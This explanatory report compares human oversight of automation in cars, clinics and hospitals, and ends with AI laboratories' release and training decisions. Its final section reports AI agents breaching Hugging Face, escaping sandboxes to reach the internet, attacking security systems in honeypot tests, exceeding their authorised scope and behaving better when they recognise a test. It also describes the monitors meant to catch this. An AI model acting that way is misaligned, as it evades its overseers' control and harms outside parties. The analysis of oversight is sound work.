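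Tesla's system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also leaves responsibility with the driver. In 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation covering 3.2 million Teslas, a step that could lead to a recall. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the investigation began with crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. A missing alert is most dangerous for drivers who have learned to wait for one. UN Regulation 157 requires an automated car to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control, but a supervising driver has no such guarantee.

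It is hard to say whether stricter monitoring has reduced inattention on real roads. The clearest evidence that it can is still the Volvo experiment, where reminders largely ended the longest glances away, but more than a quarter of drivers crashed anyway. In that experiment, a person in the back seat watched each driver on video and triggered the reminders by fixed rules, which may be better monitoring than a camera in a production car provides.

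Hands-on-wheel checks, meant to confirm that the driver is ready, can also be a nuisance and cause unplanned handoffs. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver described forgetting to nudge the wheel during a phone call until the car beeped and switched its automation off. Another said it was hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot, Tesla's older system.

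Crash totals don't settle the matter either. Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reports how far customers have driven with their hands off the wheel. The Wall Street Journal counts 32 crashes, three of them fatal, that Ford has reported since 2021 and in which its driving automation may have been on. Dividing crashes by miles would mislead, because some of the crashes may have happened outside hands-free mode, and the miles come from highways that Ford selected. Ford says that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention", but investigators doubt that they do.

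American investigators also lack records. The NTSB says no federal rule requires such systems to store data during a crash. Under UN Regulation 157, by contrast, the driver can't switch the system on unless its recorder is working. It also requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it drives itself. That ability would have helped in San Antonio whether or not the driver was looking at the road.

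## AI findings handed to clinicians, and alerts that block an order

Clinicians usually have minutes to respond to a warning about a prescription, compared with the seconds a driver has to answer a takeover request, and they often have information about the patient that the software lacks. But such warnings arrive all day, and clinicians tend to ignore most of them, as Strom and Schinnar point out in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011). Medicine differs from the earlier cases in that researchers have tested many of its safeguards on real patients, sometimes in randomised trials.

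### Red, yellow and green

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who usually works alone after three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. In 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic medical record that asked a language model for feedback. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that replaced it in January 2025, which needs no button.

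The AI Consult tool reverses the usual roles: the AI reviews the clinician's work, and the clinician decides how to respond to any objection. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What the clinician must do |
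|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open it |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up | Open and acknowledge it before continuing |

The red pop-up forces the clinician to open the warning, but the clinician can acknowledge it and leave the treatment unchanged.

Penda found the right moment for the check by trial and error. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. In another, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of whatever the clinician was still typing, which could produce a series of needless pop-ups. The model also raised too many red alerts about gaps in patients'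 histories. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold while keeping red alerts for missing vital signs.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits by 106 clinicians, 57 with the tool and 49 without. For those without it, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, then graded the records of 5,666 visits.

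The table covers March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
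| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The graders evidently applied a strict standard, since they found a treatment error in more than half of ordinary visits. Two physicians judging whether the same visit contained an error agreed only a little better than chance, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Poor agreement makes a real difference harder to detect, so it doesn't account for the result.

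A more serious doubt is that the graders saw only the written record. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Longer notes could account for much of the gain in history-taking, but they are less likely to explain the drop in wrong prescriptions. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the graders and employed several of the authors.

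When the last check of a treatment came back green, the graders still found an error in 34% of visits, compared with 54% after yellow and 68% after red. The colours sort visits by risk, but a clinician who takes a green tick to mean there is no error will often be wrong.

### What coaching changed

During the first month, the tool barely affected what clinicians did. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the visit was red. This share started at 35–40% in both the group that could see the alerts and the group that couldn't. Penda's reviewers found most of the red alerts sound, so the clinicians had little reason to reject so many.

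Some clinicians were probably not seeing the alerts in time. The model had slowed as more clinicians used it at once, so Penda rebuilt the software to return answers in under three seconds on average. Other clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, and Penda coached them to write during the visit. It also chose a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, and sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among their peers, which surprised many of them.

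The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and by 13% afterwards. Penda repaired the software and began the coaching at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The coaching also didn't have a lasting effect on everyone, as the tenth of clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

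Clinicians with the tool also made fewer errors before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. They may have learned better medicine, or only how to write notes that the model doesn't flag. This is some evidence against Mitchell and colleagues' concern that overseeing AI wears people down. The clinicians here kept doing the work themselves, and the AI commented afterwards.

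An infant's death during the first month shows why clinicians are made to acknowledge alerts. The infant arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool raised several red alerts advising the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible and Penda had not started to record acknowledgements.

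### Whether patients did better

In July, Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with prompting a referral she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A 2026 trial examined whether such cases add up to better health.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Independent Kenyan physicians judged each case without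 knowing which group it came from.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the tool, presumably because the two groups of clinicians were spread very differently across the clinics. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no reliable benefit. It was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest improvement. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that measuring a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

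The trial confirmed that records improved. Among 2,000 visits that the physicians reviewed, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times higher with the tool. Better plans may not measurably improve outcomes, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway.

Another explanation is that clinicians still often did not do everything the alerts advised. The physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians ignored the advice in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. The most common problem was apparently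 that clinicians followed only part of the advice, which requiring them to acknowledge an alert can't prevent.

The trial also tested AI Consult without the earlier campaign that had made the difference, as Penda added no incentives or enforcement to promote the tool. The trial began four days after the first study ended, and some clinicians in its control group had presumably used the tool until then. If they had already learned from the alerts, the comparison would understate the benefit.

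### Google's overseeing physician

Google tested the more familiar arrangement, in which the AI does the work and a person approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that interviews a patient by text. It may ask anything relevant but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend a treatment for that patient. A system trained to be helpful may give in to a worried patient, so a second model checks each reply and rewrites any that contains such advice.

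After the interview, g-AMIE writes a structured note for a physician and drafts a message to the patient with the likely diagnosis and next steps. The physician reads both beside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This review is a hard gate, so the patient receives no advice until the physician decides. The physician can do the review at any time because the patient is not waiting in a live conversation.

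In the test, actors played patients in 60 written scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers were also barred from giving advice. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and a separate panel graded the results.

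| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct first diagnosis, as graded by an AI | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Good overall quality after the physician's review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Message to the patient accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
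| Physician's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The human interviewers were at a disadvantage because physicians learn to question and diagnose patients at the same time, and few of them interview patients by typing. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of professions.

The last row matters more for a handoff. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases improved the diagnosis in 6.7% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. A better draft leaves more room for edits to make it worse, so some of that pattern would appear even with careful reviewers. But the panel also judged that the physicians had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases. The physicians believed that about 40% of the sections they read needed clinically significant changes, so they were evidently making an effort, but it did not reliably improve the outcome.

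The grading may have missed the value of some of the physicians' edits. Interviews and a review of the notes showed that physicians consistently removed details the AI had invented and added advice on when to seek urgent care. The physicians and the panel may also have had different purposes in mind, because a real note serves billing and later treatment as well as the patient. Several physicians wanted to ask the patient a quick question, but the screen only let them send the message or order a new consultation.

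The physicians spent about 40% less time on each g-AMIE case than other physicians had spent on complete text consultations in an earlier study. Because the comparison is between two experiments and typed consultations are slow, the time saved over an ordinary appointment is unknown. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. Physicians described the reading and editing as hard work.

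Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and the patients were actors. The study supports the claim that an AI can prepare a case well for a physician, but it gives little support to the idea that requiring a reviewer's signature makes the AI's diagnoses safer, at least when the reviewer has no training in the task.

### A nearly unskippable alert in Philadelphia

AI Consult lets the clinician carry on after reading a warning. Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stricter alternative, an alert that blocks the order. It covered the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists were already phoning clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together.

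The new alert blocked the order for the second drug, with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician ordering warfarin could stop the antibiotic, and the warfarin order would then go through. A clinician who urgently needed the antibiotic had to call the pharmacy. Clinicians could order both drugs without calling only if they stated that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one kind of pneumonia, which they did just seven times.

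The ethics board at first questioned the trial because it thought the alert so certain to work that withholding it from half the clinicians might be wrong. It approved the study on condition that the researchers checked for harm every month. In August 2006 they randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the alert or to the usual phone call. For the phone call group, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared.

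| | Blocking alert | Usual phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who triggered it | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Times it appeared, or would have | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Clinician reordered it | 83 | 128 |

The alert changed behaviour substantially. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

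The monthly checks found four patients in the alert group whose treatment was delayed or missed. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, never got a preventive course of it. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four came to harm. The board still stopped the trial after about six months of a planned seven. "The intervention worked," Strom concluded, but he told HealthExec's *AIM Feature* that it was "unethical for people not to get" drugs they needed.

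Four patients out of 52 is about one in 13, a high rate for a safety device. The trial can't show whether the alert prevented more harm than it risked, because nobody counted the patients who bled in either group. The board therefore weighed known delays against an unknown benefit. Stopping was defensible on that evidence, but a count of bleeds might have strengthened or weakened the case for it.

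The trial's measure of success was also unreliable. It counted a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed as a success, so harm from the alert could improve the main result. It may also have missed some successes. Warfarin accounted for 78 of the 83 reorders, according to HealthExec, and some of those clinicians may have followed the alert by stopping the antibiotic and then ordering warfarin again, which would have counted as a failure.

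The delays occurred because a patient whose drug order is blocked goes without the drug while the illness continues. When Claude Code blocks a deletion, the files stay where they are and the programmer can try again tomorrow. Neither blocking nor allowing the order is a safe default for a patient who may need both drugs. A hard stop suits an order that is never right, such as Citigroup's $444 billion basket, but prescribing warfarin with this antibiotic was sometimes right.

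An alert that requires a response but doesn't block the order may have no added effect. A companion trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested an alert about warfarin and a group of common painkillers that clinicians had to answer before continuing. It did no better than a standard passive alert.

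Most prescribing alerts seem to help more than that. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of those that followed patients reported better outcomes. Its exceptions include the Philadelphia delays and a study in which wound infections rose after an alert was introduced to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Reviews like this one probably overstate the benefits of alerts somewhat, since hospitals have little reason to publish failures.

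### Barcodes on the doorframe

A clinician who can't override a check may still find a way around it. Many hospitals require nurses to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine before giving a dose. The software compares both with the prescription and warns of a wrong patient, drug, dose or time. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses used such systems in five American hospitals by shadowing them, interviewing staff and analysing records of overridden alerts.

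Researchers identified 15 kinds of workaround to barcode checks on medicines. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on computer carts, doorframes and their belt rings, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Some scanned medicines for several patients in advance and carried them on one cart. Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medicines they charted.

Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 causes, most of them in the equipment or the ward. Wristbands were soaked, chewed or missing. Medicine labels were torn, smudged or covered by another label, and some medicines had no barcode. Scanner batteries ran down, the wireless network dropped out, and emergencies left no time to scan. A nurse with a sleeping patient, a wet wristband and a late dose could get past the software by scanning a spare barcode sticker, while following the procedure might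 mean finding someone to print a new band.

Managers can count overrides because the log records them, but a scan of a sticker on the doorframe looks the same in the log as a scan of the wristband. The nurse might then walk into the wrong room even though the software accepted the scan. A "could not scan" button that recorded the reason would have been safer, because the hospital could have used the reasons to find the problems with the wristbands and batteries.

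### Scripts for passing on a patient

Hospital doctors also hand patients over to one another at each change of shift, and they forget to mention things. The designs that guard against this give people a fixed order in which to talk, and they rarely block anything.

The best-tested handoff script is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points in their own words and asks questions. This is similar to the compulsory questions about an AI's plan, except that a colleague can correct a wrong answer.

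Starmer, Spector and colleagues (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014) introduced the I-PASS handoff program in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada and compared six months before with six months after. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs took no longer, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

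The study had no comparison hospitals, so something else might have improved care in the same period. Harm that nobody could have prevented, such as a reaction to a drug the patient had never taken, hardly changed, at 3.0 and 2.8 events per 100 admissions. This suggests that the researchers had not merely become less thorough at finding problems, since that figure should then have fallen too. But the improvement was statistically significant at only six of the nine hospitals, and the doctors got far more than a script, including workshops, role-play, observation by senior staff with feedback, and a campaign to change habits on the ward.

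### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The surgical safety checklist has the best-known result in this field, but later findings complicated it. The checklist has 19 items in three parts, which the operating team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms, for example, the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had preventive antibiotics.

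*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied hospitals across the province that adopted checklists, comparing the three months before adoption with the three months after in each hospital.

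| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Deaths nearly halved in the first study. In Ontario neither change was statistically significant, although the results are consistent with a fall in deaths of up to a fifth.

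One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams filled in the checklist without doing the checks. The province made hospitals publish their compliance, which gave them a reason to get every box ticked whether or not the checks were done, and they reported using checklists in nearly every operation. In *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial on the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that filling in the form is different from doing the checks, which takes training, local adaptation and time. This explanation fits what Bainbridge observed about log sheets in process plants, but it remains an inference because the Ontario researchers had no observers in the operating rooms.

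The other explanation is that the first study overestimated the effect. It compared each hospital with its own past, and the surgical teams knew that researchers were watching. Its patients also had more to gain. Teams carried out all six of the basic safety measures that the researchers tracked in only 34% of operations before the checklist and 57% afterwards. Ontario's hospitals started with half the death rate and presumably took most of these measures already, so a reminder couldn't add much.

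Both explanations are probably partly right. Further training should lower the death rate if the teams were ticking boxes without doing the checks, but change it little if they were already doing them.

### Why some steps helped

Clinicians tended to follow a step when doing it properly was about as easy as evading it. Penda's pop-up took seconds to read and appeared while the clinician could still change the prescription. With the barcode check, when a battery was dead or a wristband was wet, scanning properly took far more effort than scanning a sticker on a belt. Threatening nurses with discipline would not have fixed the equipment.

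A block also needs a quick way to release the order when the block is wrong. The Philadelphia alert had one, a phone call to the pharmacy, but at least some clinicians seem to have read "completely prohibited" and given up. If every blocked order had gone automatically to a pharmacist who had to answer within an hour, the pharmacist could have released the urgent ones without waiting for a busy resident to call. No trial has compared this arrangement with the phone call.

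The successful programmes also measured something closer to the purpose of the step than whether staff had completed it. Starmer and colleagues counted errors, while Ontario reported form completion. Penda counted the problems that remained after the clinician had acknowledged a pop-up, because a count of acknowledgements would have reached 100% by design. Clinicians could still game Penda's figure, since they may be able to turn a red alert yellow by adding a sentence to the notes without examining the patient again.

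It is hard to credit the steps alone for these results. I-PASS came with a training campaign, and the alerts at Penda did little until the coaching began and the software sped up. A company that copies only the pop-up or the script may see little benefit, as in Ontario. The studies also don't show how long the gains last. The main part of Korom and colleagues' study ran for seven weeks and Starmer and colleagues' follow-up for six months, while the Philadelphia alert was already losing its effect after three months.

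## Decisions to release or keep training a model at AI laboratories

A red alert at Penda Health concerned one patient, but when an AI laboratory decides to release a model or keep training one, a handful of people decide for everyone the model may affect. These decisions are rare enough that approval fatigue is a minor worry. But the people making them work for the company that profits from a release, and AI now produces much of the evidence they read.

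Most of the recent cases come from OpenAI. Between July and October 2026, it paused training twice and held back a model it had planned to release. In February of that year, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause.

### Who signs off a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" makes known routes to severe harm much easier, where severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at "Critical" opens an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and until OpenAI has specified them, it must "halt further development".

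Before OpenAI releases a model, staff test it and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could still happen, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

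OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a decision by the company's leadership. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it, and under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". Final approval belongs to an executive who is responsible for the company's growth, whereas GitHub doesn't let programmers approve their own pull requests. Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and only if it chooses to step in.

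OpenAI's response to missing evidence depends on the kind of evidence. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model has crossed a threshold when the company can't tell, which is a safe default. If OpenAI can't show that the safeguards are good enough, the framework rules out deployment. The framework also sets a lower bar for serious harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

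This process is weakest when a test wrongly makes a model look harmless. If the model's scores on the automated tests stay below thresholds that OpenAI set in advance, the advisory group may conclude that nothing more is needed, and nobody then has to prove that the safeguards work. OpenAI recognises part of this problem and treats any one test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model or keep training it. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), high-risk cases also went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now assesses dangers and protections in Risk Reports and sets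 out planned improvements in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. As at OpenAI, the final decision stays inside the company.

### How much of the evidence AI produces

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figure is evidence about AI that AI produced. It covers research in general and doesn't show what share of the safety testing Claude does.

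In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the document that reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that ran its own evaluations and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. Even without intending to, a model could make a release look safer by mistaking a real sign of danger for a bug and "fixing" it, which would lower the measured risk.

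OpenAI relies on AI at least as heavily during training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, roughly every word, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These read the model's reasoning and actions and look for data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A person gets involved only when the system raises an alert.

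Nobody could read everything that thousands of agents write, so an AI has to check their work, and it may fail in the same places as the AI it is checking. Even the human testers in Anthropic's permission study caught few of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. Two models from the same company, trained on similar data, may share more blind spots than a person and a model do.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this as a limit on its evaluations, along with the question of whether test results carry over to real use. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten would misbehave seriously in use and that a test exposes 80% of those models. After a pass, the chance that the model is a bad one is

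(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%

If half of the bad models that the test would have exposed recognise it and behave well, the test exposes only 40% of bad models, and a model that passes has about a 6% chance of being bad. The decision-maker sees the same report whether or not models recognise the test.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its evidence included a honeypot test, described in *Path to Astra* (2026). The test gives a model a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted the attack in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a model that recognised the trap would also score zero.

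Laboratories can test their monitors with planted faults. OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests that testers train a deliberately hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and measure how often the monitors catch it. It also suggests that a company should count human responders as a safeguard only after showing that they reliably understand the monitors' alerts and act on them before significant harm occurs. Few of the handoffs in the earlier sections would meet that standard.

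### How long an alert takes to reach a person

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report and Fortune date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's monitoring at the time focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all training runs and tests that used tools.

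Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI has since widened the monitoring and published some detection times.

| Case | When the alert came |
|---|---|
| July incident, as it happened | OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended |
| July incident, replayed through the new monitoring | About 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face |
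| September incident, live | Within 15 minutes; a person began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later |

The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI built the new system knowing what the July agents had done, whereas in September the system caught something nobody had shown it.

An alert must also lead to a decision. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as a safe default should. But the pause still depends on someone, perhaps tired and paged at three in the morning, deciding to stop an expensive run. OpenAI also allows 30 minutes for the alert itself, so a run could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble.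 In late September OpenAI recommended that the system also pause the affected run automatically.

Every false alarm takes some of the responders' attention, and an automatic pause makes each one more disruptive. Clinicians at Penda had to deal with alerts all day, and OpenAI's responders will do better only if the most serious alerts remain rare.

### Three decisions in 2026

OpenAI's announcements attribute the decisions below to the company as a whole, but under its framework the chief executive or a delegate would have made them.

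| Decision | Trigger | Relevant rule | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: two-week pause in some training, largest run on hold | The July incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Halt development at Critical until safeguards are specified | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| September: pause of tool use by the most capable models | A research model reached the internet during training | Pause the activity if staff can't clear an alert | Training resumed on 1 October |
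| September: GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Internal tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope | Safety review before release | Still held back on 18 November |

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model is rewarded for completing tasks. OpenAI was also delaying its largest planned run while it tried smaller ones and gathered evidence that its safeguards worked.

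The halt rule in the framework covers this situation almost exactly, but OpenAI didn't cite it. It said it wanted to take the time needed to meet its standards and had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Some Astra training and testing continued where it met the new security requirements, while many other workloads stayed paused. This reading of the rule is defensible, because the rule applies only until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards. But OpenAI writes those specifications itself, so it can lift the halt by writing a standard that its current work already meets.

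The standard was also new. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It set out its requirements for Astra in blog posts, restarted the large run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. It released Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which was 27 days after the first warning.

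OpenAI used the delay to tighten the isolation of its research systems, extend its monitoring and restrict Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. But outsiders can't tell whether it would have withheld Astra if the work had taken six months.

On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, a model in training got past a network filter and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped that run, which the August rule for uncleared alerts would have required if staff confirmed the breach. It then announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. No published rule required this wider pause. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, so the September breach may not have been the only reason for it.

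During the pause, OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, at most eleven days after the breach. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

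Before restarting a run, OpenAI used its best agents to attack its own defences. These attacks probably provided the most convincing evidence it produced before the restart, because it is easy to tell whether an agent got out. A future model could still find a route that the current ones missed. OpenAI had told the public only that it would restart when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that nobody outside the company could check.

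On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, uses milder wording, giving the model as an example of those the company holds back when they need more time to meet its safety standards.

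This case is the best evidence that OpenAI's gate can stop a release. An escape had prompted the September pause and partly prompted the August one. In this case, ordinary tests produced a bad result before the public had access, and OpenAI lost a planned launch because of it. The predecessor had stayed within its authorised scope better than earlier models, so the result also shows that OpenAI can't assume a newer version will behave as well as the one before it.

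It is less clear whether a rule stopped the release. In September OpenAI announced that it had introduced a compulsory test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) before Astra's wider use inside the company. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public. But the company decides what counts as passing, and it says in its post only that the advisory group "may" review such decisions. A published pass mark, set before the tests, would make it much harder to argue for a release once the results were in.

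### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, while much of its training was paused, OpenAI proposed a stricter requirement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

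Moving from capability thresholds to safety cases mainly changes the burden of proof. Instead of continuing unless a test shows danger, work stops unless somebody can show that continuing is safe enough, so missing evidence counts against continuing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed the method for both development and deployment decisions.

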